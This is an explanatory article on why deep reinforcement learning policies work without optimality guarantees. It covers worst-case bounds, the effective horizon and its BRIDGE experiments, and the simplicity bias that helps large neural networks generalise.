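# Why learned AI policies generalise well without optimality guarantees

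## What a learned policy is and what an optimality guarantee would promise

A learned policy is a trained neural network that chooses actions. It may steer a character in a video game, move the joints of a robot arm, or write code. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions for reward, has a well-developed theory of optimal policies. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward on average. Very little of that theory applies to the networks people train, and its worst-case results make such training look hopeless. Many of these networks still perform well, some in situations that did not appear in their training.

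### The vocabulary, in a maze

A robot in a maze of 25 squares with one exit can move north, south, east or west. The square it is on is the *state*, and the four moves are the *actions*. The robot loses 1 point for every move until it gets out, and gains 20 points for getting out. These changes in points are the *rewards*. One run through the maze is an *episode*, the number of decisions in it is the *horizon* (say ten), and the total reward over the episode is the *return*. If the shortest way out takes six moves, the best possible return is 20 − 6 = 14.

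A *policy* is a rule that maps what the robot observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A list with one move for each of the 25 squares is a policy, and so is choosing each move by rolling a four-sided die. An *optimal policy* has an expected return that no other policy exceeds. The *Q-function* of a policy gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a particular state and following that policy afterwards. If the policy always takes the shortest route to the exit, the correct first move has a Q-value of 14, while a first move into a neighbouring dead end has a Q-value of 12, because the robot spends one move going in and one coming back. The Q-function of an optimal policy is enough to solve the maze, since picking the action with the highest value in every square is optimal.

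For this maze, the whole Q-function fits in a table of 25 × 4 = 100 numbers. A robot that steers by camera can't use a table, because there are far more possible images than any table could list. Instead, a neural network takes the image as input and computes its output from a large set of shared numbers, its parameters. Because the parameters are shared, an adjustment made after an experience in one corridor changes the network's behaviour in all the others. This lets the network do something sensible in a corridor it has never seen, but it also means that most of the proofs no longer hold.

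### How people train policies

In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error. Some algorithms learn a Q-function and use it to choose actions. DQN, which became known for playing Atari games, does this with a neural network. Other algorithms, called *policy gradient* methods, adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise expected return. In effect, they make an action more probable when good returns tend to follow it. PPO, the most widely used policy gradient method, performs several updates on each batch of experience and limits how much the training objective can increase as the policy moves away from the one that collected the batch.

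Behaviour cloning learns from demonstrations instead of rewards. Someone who knows the maze drives the robot through it a few hundred times, and the network learns to predict the driver's move from the camera image. This is supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a network to label photographs. But the network's mistakes can take the robot to squares the driver never visited, where further mistakes may accumulate.

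Developers pretrain a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, then fine-tune it on example answers, on rewards, or on both. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the resulting model as a policy in the sense used above, with the prompt as the state, a complete answer as a single action, and a reward that scores the answer. The key quantity in the paper's analysis is the pretrained model's *coverage*, measured by the average number of answers one would have to sample to get a best one.

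### Which guarantees exist

An optimality guarantee is a proof that training will return an optimal or near-optimal policy within a stated amount of data. The usual form has two tolerances. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π and J* for the best achievable, and ask for the smallest number of steps after which

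P( J(π) ≥ J* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In the maze, ε = 2 would allow the policy that enters the dead end once, and δ = 0.05 would allow one training run in twenty to fail. Many theorems guarantee less. Some show convergence in the limit without bounding the number of steps. Others show only that training approaches a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero but the policy may still be poor.

The standard result for Q-learning belongs to the version with a table. After each move from state s to state s′, the algorithm changes one entry:

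Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ].

Here r is the reward just received, α is a step size, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a discount factor below 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay and serves in place of a fixed horizon. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the conditions under which the table converges to the optimal Q-function with probability one. The sets of states and actions must be finite, the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often, rewards must stay bounded, and the step sizes must shrink, but not so fast that learning stalls.

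A network breaks the assumption that values are stored in a table, and its estimates can diverge as a result. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and γ is 0.99. Every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. Suppose a single parameter w sets both estimates, to w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. An update from state 1 moves w towards 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, while an update from state 2 moves it only slightly back towards zero. If both states are equally common in the data, w grows without limit unless it starts at zero, even though w = 0 would give the correct value for both states. If the data come from running the system, which spends nearly all its time in state 2, w shrinks to zero.

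This can happen only when a learner combines an approximate value function, targets computed from its own estimates, and data from a different source than the policy being evaluated. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, called this combination the deadly triad. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), any two of the ingredients are safe together, but in a six-state environment that Baird built in 1995, all three sent the weights of Q-learning to infinity. Bista's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DQN has all three. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that researchers mostly used linear approximators before DQN's first successes, and only afterwards ran experiments to study when training converges despite the triad. Theory has partly caught up. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes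 a modified Q-learning that is provably stable, but its accuracy is limited by how well a linear function can fit the true values.

Policy gradient has a much cleaner guarantee in one classical control problem, the linear quadratic regulator. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the control force, the cost is quadratic in both, and the policy is a matrix K that converts state into force. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that gradient descent on K finds the global optimum efficiently. That was far from obvious, because two controllers can each have a finite cost while the one halfway between them has an infinite cost. The proof rests on an inequality between the excess cost and the size of the gradient:

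C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ ‖∇C(K)‖².

Wherever the gradient is nearly zero, the controller is nearly optimal, so training cannot get stuck at a controller that is far from optimal. The result requires an initial controller that already keeps the system stable, and starting states that cover every direction. The inequality no longer follows if a neural network replaces K or a walking robot replaces the linear system.

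Policy gradient methods also have convergence guarantees when the policy is a table, with a separate parameter for each action in each state. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved global convergence for such policies. If the gradients are exact, one variant, which rescales the gradient before each step, needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) iterations to come within ε of the optimal value. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 that is 2,000, however many states there are. For the plain method with the usual softmax parameters (exponentials scaled to sum to one), the paper proved convergence without a rate. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) then showed that the number of iterations can be the number of states raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). A convergence theorem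 can therefore hold for a procedure that would take too long to finish in practice. If the policy is a network instead of a table, it may also be unable to represent an optimal policy.

*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives a convergence theorem for PPO in a form closer to the one used in practice. The theorem bounds the smallest gradient reached during training, which concerns stationary points and does not bound the distance to the optimum. It also assumes a well-behaved critic, the component that estimates how much better an action is than average. Any systematic error in the critic leaves a term in the bound that more training does not remove. The authors call their constants "huge" and offer the result as structural understanding.

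For language models, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which sampling from the pretrained model would find a best answer within six tries on average, but the number of steps plain policy gradient needs grows exponentially as the tolerance ε shrinks. The average reward rises throughout training, even though the probability of the best answer collapses at first. They also prove positive results for modified algorithms that repeatedly reset the policy to which training is anchored. These results hold for policies that are linear on top of frozen pretrained features, but developers commonly let training change the features as well.

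### The worst case, in numbers

How much data could an unlucky environment demand? Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, answer this for deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. They count the steps N an algorithm needs for at least an even chance of returning an exactly optimal policy. With A actions and horizon T, some algorithm always manages with

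N ≤ T ⌈Aᵀ/2⌉,

and for every algorithm there is an environment that forces N ≥ T(⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ − 1). (The brackets mean rounding up.)

The upper bound comes from trying half of the Aᵀ possible action sequences in random order and keeping the best. This gives an even chance of having found an optimal sequence, and each try takes T steps. The lower bound comes from a branching tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a new state and exactly one complete sequence earns a reward of 1, at its last step. A failed episode rules out one sequence but gives no information about the rest, so no method can do better than trying new sequences one at a time.

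With four actions and a horizon of 10, there are 1,048,576 possible action sequences and the bound is about 5.2 million steps, which is feasible in a simulator. With a horizon of 50, the bound is about 3 × 10³¹ steps, which would take around 10¹⁵ years at a billion steps a second.

The 25-square maze differs from that tree because thousands of different routes pass through the same squares. An algorithm that tracks what it has tried and deliberately tries the rest needs at most states × actions × horizon steps, which here is 25 × 4 × 10 = 1,000. But real environments can have tens of millions of states, and PPO and DQN explore largely through random actions rather than systematically. The worst case for random exploration is still exponential.

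Deep reinforcement learning algorithms still often succeed. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, the worst-case formula gives roughly 10²⁵ training steps, but PPO and DQN each found an optimal policy in under 1.5 million. Laidlaw and colleagues report that, across 155 deterministic benchmark environments, PPO reached an exact optimum within five million training steps in 95 and DQN in 117, while neither did in 36. The researchers propose that the algorithms often succeed because many environments have a short effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps an agent must look ahead if its later actions are random.

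They could recognise an optimum only because they had listed every state of every environment and computed the best return separately. The training runs themselves gave no proof of optimality. Without a guarantee, no one can prove in advance that the trained policy will be optimal, and it could turn out to be optimal, slightly worse or useless. A slightly worse policy is often good enough, as when a delivery robot takes eight moves instead of six but still delivers the parcel.

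### What "generalises well" can mean

The phrase covers three separate questions, and a yes to one is only weak evidence of a yes to the others. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) distinguish the corresponding kinds of test in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

*Does training find a good policy at all?* The robot is trained and tested in the same maze, just as agents in much classical work on Atari games are trained and tested on the same game. The convergence theorems and the worst-case bound are about this question. The robot can succeed without generalising across mazes, because a memorised list of moves is enough in a deterministic maze with a fixed start.

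One test of generalisation is whether a policy works in new situations of the same kind as those it trained on. For example, a robot might train on some of the mazes a program generates and be tested on others. The test mazes are *in-distribution* because they come from the same generator. In Procgen, a suite of video games with generated levels, the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range. The difference between training and test performance is the *generalisation gap*. Kirk and colleagues warn that the gap can mislead on its own, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly in training and testing and so has a gap of zero. An optimality guarantee could in principle extend to new mazes if the draw of a maze is treated as part of the random starting state and training keeps drawing fresh ones. If training used a fixed set of 200 mazes, the guarantee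 would cover only the average over those 200.

*Does the policy work in situations of a different kind?* The mazes might be larger than any in training, or have locked doors, or the camera angle might be different. None of the guarantees above covers these *out-of-distribution* tests. Kirk and colleagues doubt that anyone can improve this sort of generalisation for all new situations at once, because without assumptions about how they differ from the old ones, improving performance in some may worsen it in others.

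Optimality in one environment is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalising to others. A robot that has memorised the shortest route out of its training maze is optimal there but will probably drive into a wall in another maze. A robot that follows the wall on its left seldom takes the shortest route, but given enough moves it gets out of every maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall.

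## Why random exploration often finds good policies

Random exploration has almost no chance of finding a good policy in the branching tree of the worst-case theorem. In most benchmark environments, however, random play gives enough information to identify the best next move, even if every random episode goes badly.

A robot is in a long corridor, two squares from an exit on its right, with five moves remaining. As in the maze, it loses 1 point per move and earns 20 for getting out. It chooses its first move deliberately and flips a coin for each of the rest. Its expected return is about 9.1 if it first moves right and about −2.4 if it first moves left. These are the Q-values of the random policy. They are far below the returns of a competent robot, which would get 18 after moving right and 16 after moving left. But they rank the two moves correctly, and the robot needs only the ranking to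 choose a move.

### The BRIDGE environments

Laidlaw and colleagues could check exactly how often the ranking is right in environments that people use, because they had a complete table of each of their 155 deterministic environments. Their collection, BRIDGE, contains 67 environments made from Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, and 33 from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent picks up keys, opens doors and walks to a goal. The environments have between 3 and 18 actions, and between a few dozen and tens of millions of states.

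To build the tables, a program put the simulator into a known state, took an action it had not yet taken there, and recorded the reward and the next state. It repeated this until it had tried every action in every state it had found. An Atari state takes 10 to 12 kilobytes, so 100 million of them would fill more than a terabyte without compression. To keep the search feasible, the researchers ended every game after 10 to 200 decisions, and in nearly all the Atari games they let the agent act only twice a second.

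For each environment, they then asked whether it is optimal to always take the action with the highest Q-value under random play, and whether PPO finds an optimal policy within five million steps.

| | PPO succeeds | PPO fails |
|---|---|---|
| Best action under random play is always truly best | 80 | 24 |
| It is not always best | 15 | 36 |

The property holds in 104 of the 155 environments, about two thirds. PPO solved 77% of the environments that have it and 29% of those that lack it. That is a strong association for such a crude test, but 39 environments don't fit the pattern. PPO solved 15 environments that lack the property, most of which need a little lookahead. It failed in 24 that have the property, and the size of the differences between the Q-values explains many of these failures.

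### GORP, an algorithm that only plays randomly

If random play ranks actions correctly, a very simple algorithm should work. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote one called GORP, for Greedy Over Random Policy. Its simplest form works as follows.

1. For each possible first action, play m episodes that start with that action and continue at random.
2. Average the m returns for each action, and fix the action with the highest average as the first move for good.
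3. Replay the fixed first move, test each possible second action in the same way, and fix the best one.
4. Continue until every one of the T moves is fixed.

GORP never revises a decision and has no neural network. It still found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the BRIDGE environments.

It is also easy to analyse, because its exploration never depends on what it has learned about later moves. Each estimate is a plain average of independent random episodes. With T decisions, A actions to test at each, m episodes per action and T steps per episode, it takes T²Am steps in total. This total grows with the square of the horizon T, whereas the worst-case bound grows exponentially with T.

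### Looking further ahead

Random play ranks options wrongly when a good option requires care later on. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) gives the example of a runner in a mountain race who chooses between a forest trail and a ridge trail, each of which forks once. Both forks of the forest trail lead slowly to the finish, for an average reward of 3/4. On the ridge trail, one fork leads quickly to the finish, for a reward of 1, and the other ends in a chasm, for a reward of 0. Under random play the ridge is worth 1/2 and the forest 3/4, so the greedy choice is the forest, but a runner who reliably picks the fork to the finish should take the ridge.

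One round of *value iteration* corrects the mistake. It replaces each Q-value with the immediate reward plus the best Q-value available at the next state:

Q′(s,a) = R(s,a) + max Q(s′,a′).

The ridge is now worth 1, the larger of 1 and 0, so the ranking is right. Laidlaw and colleagues use k for the amount of lookahead an environment needs. If k = 1, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values is already optimal. If k = 2, as in the mountain race, those values need one round of value iteration first, and so on. GORP handles larger k by testing every sequence of k actions before the random play begins and keeping only the first action of the best sequence. There are Aᵏ sequences, so the method is practical only for small k.

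In the worst case, k is as large as the whole horizon, T. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this with an environment in which one exact sequence of T actions earns a reward of 1, while a wrong first move immediately earns 3/4. An agent has to look ahead to the end to see that this first move was a mistake. Such cases are uncommon among the BRIDGE environments that PPO can solve, where k is mostly 1 and seldom more than a few steps.

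Karwowski and Douglas describe one way PPO could get past k = 1 without explicit lookahead, which is to retrain a policy repeatedly on its own behaviour. Each round raises an action's probability in proportion to how often it has led to success under the current policy. After one round the runner takes the ridge 40% of the time, less than before, but has learned never to run into the chasm, so the ridge is now worth 1. The probability of taking the ridge then rises to 47% after the second round, 54% after the third and about 90% after the tenth. They prove that the return never falls from one round to the next, and that the process converges to an optimal policy if the starting policy gives every action some probability in every state. This idealised procedure uses exact probabilities, whereas a real training run can settle on the forest before it has sampled the ridge often enough.

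Karwowski and Douglas also tested whether *incoherence* is related to the effective horizon. Incoherence is the mismatch between how a policy acts and how it would act if it took its own future choices into account. They measured it in 140 small random environments with 4 to 122 states, deriving each policy from random play. Incoherence correlated at 0.395 with the share of actions on which random-play values are misleading, and at 0.244 with an estimate of the effective horizon. Both correlations have the expected sign, but they are modest, and the experiments involved no neural networks. The results support a link between incoherence and the effective horizon, but do little to show that PPO works the way the idealised procedure does.

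### The action gap and the effective horizon

A correct ranking of actions is of little use if the difference between their Q-values is too small to measure. The *action gap* is the smallest difference, across all states and times, between the highest Q-value and the next lower one. These are the Q-values of random play after the k − 1 rounds of value iteration.

The error of an average over m random episodes shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. To tell apart two actions whose values differ by Δ, one therefore needs roughly 1/Δ² episodes for each. With Aᵏ sequences to test, the cost of one decision grows as Aᵏ/Δ². Written as a single power of A, this gives the formula in Laidlaw and colleagues, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

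H = k + log_A(1/Δ²).

This is the *effective horizon*, and if several values of k would work, one takes the k that makes H smallest.

Suppose an environment has four actions, k = 1 and a gap of 1/8. Then 1/Δ² = 64 = 4³, so H = 1 + 3 = 4, and the number of steps needed for training scales with 4⁴ = 256 instead of 4ᵀ. Multiplying by T² gives 25,600 steps for a horizon of 10 and 640,000 for a horizon of 50, compared with a worst-case bound of about 3 × 10³¹ for the latter. Guaranteeing that every decision is correct adds a constant and a logarithmic factor. Halving the gap to 1/16 raises H to 5 and quadruples the number of steps.

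The worst-case tree, with its single rewarded sequence, has k = 1. Under random play, the correct first action has a higher value than the others, because it is the only one that ever leads to a reward. But its value is only 1/Aᵀ⁻¹ and the value of every other action is zero, so the gap is tiny and the effective horizon is about as long as the real one. If instead every correct action earns a reward immediately, the effective horizon is short and hardly grows with T. It is just as short if the environment gives all those rewards together at the end, because the random episodes run to the end and collect them. The effective horizon therefore depends on whether one good move makes a noticeable difference to the total reward when the later moves are random.

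The BRIDGE version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game notorious for its rare rewards, lasts 15 decisions with 18 actions available at each. Random play ranks the actions perfectly (k = 1), but estimating that ranking could take up to about four trillion steps, because the upper bound on the effective horizon is 8.2. In a later version with added randomness, PPO and DQN both finished with a return of zero.

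Across BRIDGE, the effective horizon tracks actual training times better than the older theories do. In environments that PPO solved, the effective-horizon bound had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. A bound based on systematic exploration, equal to states × actions × horizon, was closer to PPO's training times in absolute size, with a typical error of a factor of 20, compared with 31 for the effective-horizon bound. But its correlation was only 0.26, so it was poor at separating easy environments from hard ones. DQN's training times had a correlation of 0.77 with PPO's, so the effective-horizon bound ranked the environments about as well as running another deep learning algorithm on them did.

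The bound can also predict whether PPO will succeed at all within five million steps. With the best cut-off, it was right for 86% of the environments, whereas always guessing success would be right for 61%. The 86% slightly overstates the bound's accuracy because the cut-off was chosen using the same environments.

### Chance and neural networks

GORP learns a fixed list of moves, which fails as soon as the game involves chance. *Sticky actions* are a standard way of adding chance to a deterministic game. At every step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The agent then can't return to exactly the same state to test its next action, and may never see the same screen twice.

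The second algorithm of Laidlaw and colleagues, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), uses regression instead of averaging many returns from one state. It trains a network on returns from many different states to predict the average return for any state and action. For the decision at step i, the algorithm does the following.

1. Play m episodes, using the policies already learned for the steps before i and random actions from step i onwards.
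2. Train the network to predict, from the state and action at step i + k − 1, the total reward that followed. This estimates the random policy's Q-function.
3. Work backwards to step i with k − 1 rounds of *fitted Q-iteration*, which is value iteration with a network: train it to predict the immediate reward plus its own best estimate for the next state.
4. Freeze the resulting greedy policy for step i and move on to the next step.

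In PPO and DQN, what the network learns changes how the agent explores, which changes the data the network learns from next. This loop is a large part of why it is hard to prove results about them. SQIRL avoids the loop by keeping the earlier policies fixed and taking later actions at random while it learns step i, so all the data for that step come from one distribution. The proof then requires only that the network's average error on new samples from that distribution shrinks as the data grow, and that errors don't multiply too fast over the rounds of fitted Q-iteration. The regression therefore has to generalise in-distribution, which neural networks usually do, and explaining why is a matter for supervised learning theory. Earlier theories of exploration with function approximation made much stronger assumptions, typically that the environment itself has a linear or low-rank structure.

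With these assumptions, the number of steps SQIRL needs is exponential in the effective horizon but only polynomial in the real one. The polynomial part can still be large, because for a neural network the bound grows with the number of parameters times the number of layers. With a million parameters, it far exceeds the five million steps used in the experiments. The theorem explains why the number of steps need not grow exponentially with the real horizon, but it can't be used to predict how long a particular training run will take.

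Laidlaw and colleagues added sticky actions to all 155 BRIDGE environments and gave each algorithm five million steps. PPO reached the optimal return in 96 environments, DQN in 76, SQIRL in 69 and GORP in 26. GORP's low count confirms that a fixed list of moves is no longer enough. SQIRL succeeded in 85% of the environments where PPO and DQN both did, and in none where both failed. SQIRL's training times also correlated more strongly with PPO's (0.83) than DQN's did (0.48).

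An algorithm that explores purely at random, and looks at most five steps ahead, succeeds and fails in mostly the same environments as the standard algorithms. This is good evidence that the standard algorithms exploit the same structure, but it is indirect, because no one examined what PPO was doing internally. The comparison also somewhat favours SQIRL, because its k and m were optimised separately for each environment, while PPO and DQN were tuned less. An environment counted as solved if the average over 100 test episodes reached the optimum at any check during training, so a lucky batch could help any of the algorithms. Some of the recorded averages are higher than the true optimum.

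### Reward shaping and pretrained exploration

A measure of difficulty should also predict which interventions make an environment easier. One of the oldest is reward shaping, in which the designer adds a bonus for every step that makes visible progress, such as moving closer to the goal, and subtracts it if the agent moves back. When done properly, shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It helps random exploration because episodes that never reach the goal now have different returns, depending on the agent's first actions.

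Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid environments, with bonuses for getting nearer to the goal, opening doors and picking up objects. The change in the effective horizon correlated with the change in training time at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The worst-case bound and the bound for systematic exploration can't predict any change, because they don't depend on the rewards. An alternative measure, how far one must look ahead when ignoring all later rewards, had a correlation of only 0.20 for PPO but 0.70 for DQN.

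The researchers call their result accurate, which seems too strong. The predicted size of the change was typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, while predicting no change would have been off by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9, respectively. The effective horizon is somewhat useful for ranking shaped environments by how much easier they become, but it predicts the size of the change poorly.

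The other intervention is to start from a pretrained policy. GORP's later moves don't have to be uniformly random, and any exploration policy can choose them. If that policy is moderately competent, a good first move leads to success more often, the gap widens and the effective horizon shrinks. To test this, the researchers started PPO from pretrained policies in 82 environments. For Atari they trained the policies to imitate recorded human play, and for Procgen they trained them on 500 other levels of the same game. They report that the effective horizon, recalculated with the pretrained policy in place of the random one, predicted the change in PPO's training time well. Only one of the older bounds they compared takes the exploration policy into account, and its predictions were very inaccurate.

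Language models are the extreme case of pretrained exploration. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, noticed that a language model solving a mathematics problem acts in an unusually simple environment. Each action adds one token, a short piece of text, and has only one possible result. Different sequences of tokens always lead to different states, and the only reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They proved that in any such environment, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values is optimal.

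The Q-value of a token is the probability that random continuation from there ends in a correct answer, so it is positive exactly when some correct answer is still reachable. If one is reachable at the start, the highest Q-value is positive, and choosing that token keeps a correct answer within reach. The same holds at every later token, so the final answer is correct. The mountain race doesn't satisfy the conditions because its forest trail gives a reward of 3/4, and with intermediate rewards a safe branch can have a higher Q-value than a risky one that contains the best outcome.

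The theorem holds for exact Q-values, but no one could estimate those values by sampling random tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a single correct answer 100 tokens long, the correct first token has a random-play value of 10⁻⁴⁹⁵. As in the worst-case tree, k = 1 but the gap between the best action's value and the others is far too small to detect by sampling. ROVER, the practical algorithm from He and colleagues, therefore expresses the Q-values through the parameters of a pretrained language model, which already favours sensible continuations. ROVER also picks tokens with probabilities that rise with their Q-values, because always picking the highest-valued token would produce the same solution every time.

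On three sets of competition problems, training Qwen3-8B-Base with ROVER gave better results than standard training methods. The share of problems solved at the first attempt was 8.2 percentage points higher, and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts was 16.8 points higher. This is a practical success for a method built on evaluating one fixed policy. It is less clear how much of it the theorem explains, because the pretrained model takes the place of the random exploration used in the small games, and how well it can do so depends on its coverage of correct answers.

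### Longer games and other misses

The most obvious weakness of the evidence is that BRIDGE's horizons are short. Of the 55 Procgen levels, 34 stop after ten decisions. BRIDGE includes several Atari games at more than one length, and their effective horizons tend to grow as the games get longer. For Pong, the upper bound is 3.2 at 20 decisions, 19.6 at 50 and 70.1 at 100. For Breakout, it rises from 4.1 at 10 decisions to 114.9 at 200. When the bounds are this large, the theory no longer guarantees efficient learning. However, exact optimality is a demanding standard for a long game, because a single mistake counts as failure.

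Simple methods do surprisingly well when the goal is a high score rather than an optimal policy. Laidlaw and colleagues ran GORP with k = 1 on deterministic versions of seven full-length Atari games, which last up to 27,000 decisions, or half an hour of play. It outscored both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three more. On six full-length games with sticky actions, SQIRL beat both in three and lost to both in two. No one can compute the effective horizon of games this long, so the only support here for the effective-horizon explanation is how similarly the algorithms score.

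The explanation doesn't fit every environment. With sticky actions, PPO and DQN each solved Freeway at 40 and 50 decisions in under 750,000 steps, while SQIRL solved neither version in five million. SQIRL came close at 50 decisions, with a best return of 5.67 against an optimum of 5.75. The gap was clearer in Breakout, where PPO found the optimum at every length from 40 to 200 decisions and SQIRL found it at none. At 200 decisions, SQIRL reached 2.5 out of 3.08, and DQN only 0.78. Five steps of lookahead from random play therefore don't explain PPO's success in Breakout.

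The theory also covers only environments with a finite list of actions. GORP takes longer as the number of actions grows, and a robot arm whose motors accept any force in a range has infinitely many. Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of the environment, so a developer can't use it to predict whether training will work. The theory offers no remedy where random exploration fails. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), a survey, still finds little if any work that connects theoretically sound exploration with the heuristics deep reinforcement learning uses in practice.

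The effective horizon concerns how training finds a good policy in one environment, not whether that policy works in another. Laidlaw and colleagues chose deterministic environments for their first study partly to exclude generalisation, and they treated each Procgen level as a separate environment. SQIRL does need its network to generalise, but only to further states from the same source as its training data.

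Leaving out generalisation reduces accuracy even within a single game. In Pong cut off after 30 decisions, the effective horizon implies roughly five billion training steps. GORP needed more than 80 million, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the networks learn once how to hit the ball and reuse the skill in every rally, whereas GORP has to learn each return from scratch.

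## Why large networks tend to learn simple rules

A network can reuse one way of hitting the ball in every rally only if it treats a new screen like similar screens from its training. The training data doesn't guarantee this, because a network with millions of parameters can fit the same data in countless ways, most of them useless on new inputs. Yet training usually finds one that works. Some researchers credit the network's architecture, which makes simple rules likely before training begins. Others credit gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce error. Still others point out that trained networks compress well, and that a rule with a short description is unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck. Most of the evidence comes from supervised learning.

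### Countless rules fit the same data

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem small enough that every possible rule can be counted. A rule makes a two-way decision for each input of seven yes-or-no values, like a robot that turns left or right based on seven on/off sensors. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10³⁸ possible rules. If the training data give the right decision for 64 inputs, about 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit them perfectly, and these include every possible combination of decisions for the other 64. A learner that picked one of these rules at random would do no better than guessing on the new inputs.

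Classical learning theory avoids the problem by limiting the rules a learner can express. If only a few rules are available, none is likely to fit many examples by luck. Large networks have no such limit. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in an image dataset with random ones, and standard networks still fitted the training labels almost perfectly (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*). Their accuracy on new images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was 10%, the same as guessing (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). The same networks do well on new images when trained on the true labels, so although they can memorise, on real data they learn a rule that also works on new examples.

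### Random networks compute simple functions

Mingard and colleagues drew the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity K by how far its list of 128 outputs could be compressed. "Always turn left" compresses to almost nothing, while a list without a pattern hardly compresses at all. The probability of drawing a particular function f falls exponentially with its complexity, with an upper limit of the form

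P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b),

where a and b are constants. One reason is that many parameter settings produce the same simple function. A single large parameter near the output can make the network turn left whatever the others are, whereas an intricate function needs many parameters to have the right values together. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) gave an early version of this explanation.

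Even if each simple function is more likely than each complex one, a randomly drawn function may not be simple, because there are far more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. In an ordinary network the two effects nearly cancel, so a randomly drawn function is about as likely to have low complexity as high complexity.

To test whether this matters for learning, the researchers weakened the preference by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the number of complex functions now outweighed that advantage. The researchers trained both versions until they made no errors on 64 inputs. When the true rule was simple, the version with the weaker preference made many more errors on the remaining 64 inputs. When the true rule was very complex, both did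 badly.

A wider range of initial parameters also affects how gradient descent behaves, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that architecture is responsible. However, the researchers could also predict the complexity of the trained networks' functions fairly well without training any networks, by combining the frequencies from the random draws with the chance that functions of each complexity would fit the data. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), cites a comparison across many datasets and architectures in which, to a first approximation, gradient descent arrived at particular functions as often as random sampling would.

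### What gradient descent adds

When many solutions fit the training data, gradient descent can lead to one with small parameters even though the objective includes no term for small parameters. This is an implicit bias. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its single training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the answer 2. Any two parameters that add up to 2 fit perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (100, −98). If both start at zero, every step of gradient descent changes them by the same amount, because the two inputs are equal, and training ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. On the new input (1, 0), this solution predicts 1, while (100, −98) predicts 100. Zhang and colleagues showed that the same happens in linear regression whenever there are at least as many parameters as examples.

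*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) proposes that deep networks generalise because of how training examples interact. When many examples push the parameters in the same direction, their effects add up, so the network learns what the examples have in common before it learns the quirks of any one of them. The paper's measure of this alignment had very different values for real and random data in several vision networks. Modifying gradient descent to reduce the influence of unusual examples also reduced memorisation and improved performance on new data.

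To test how much gradient descent matters, researchers can draw parameters at random and keep only the networks that fit all the training data, a method called guess and check. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that these networks generalise about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 16 training images of handwritten zeros and sevens, collecting 2,000 networks for each method. With Chiang and colleagues' initial parameters, gradient descent reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check reached 82.8%. But those parameters were so large that the gradients almost vanished once the network classified every training image correctly, so training effectively stopped early. With a standard initialisation, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

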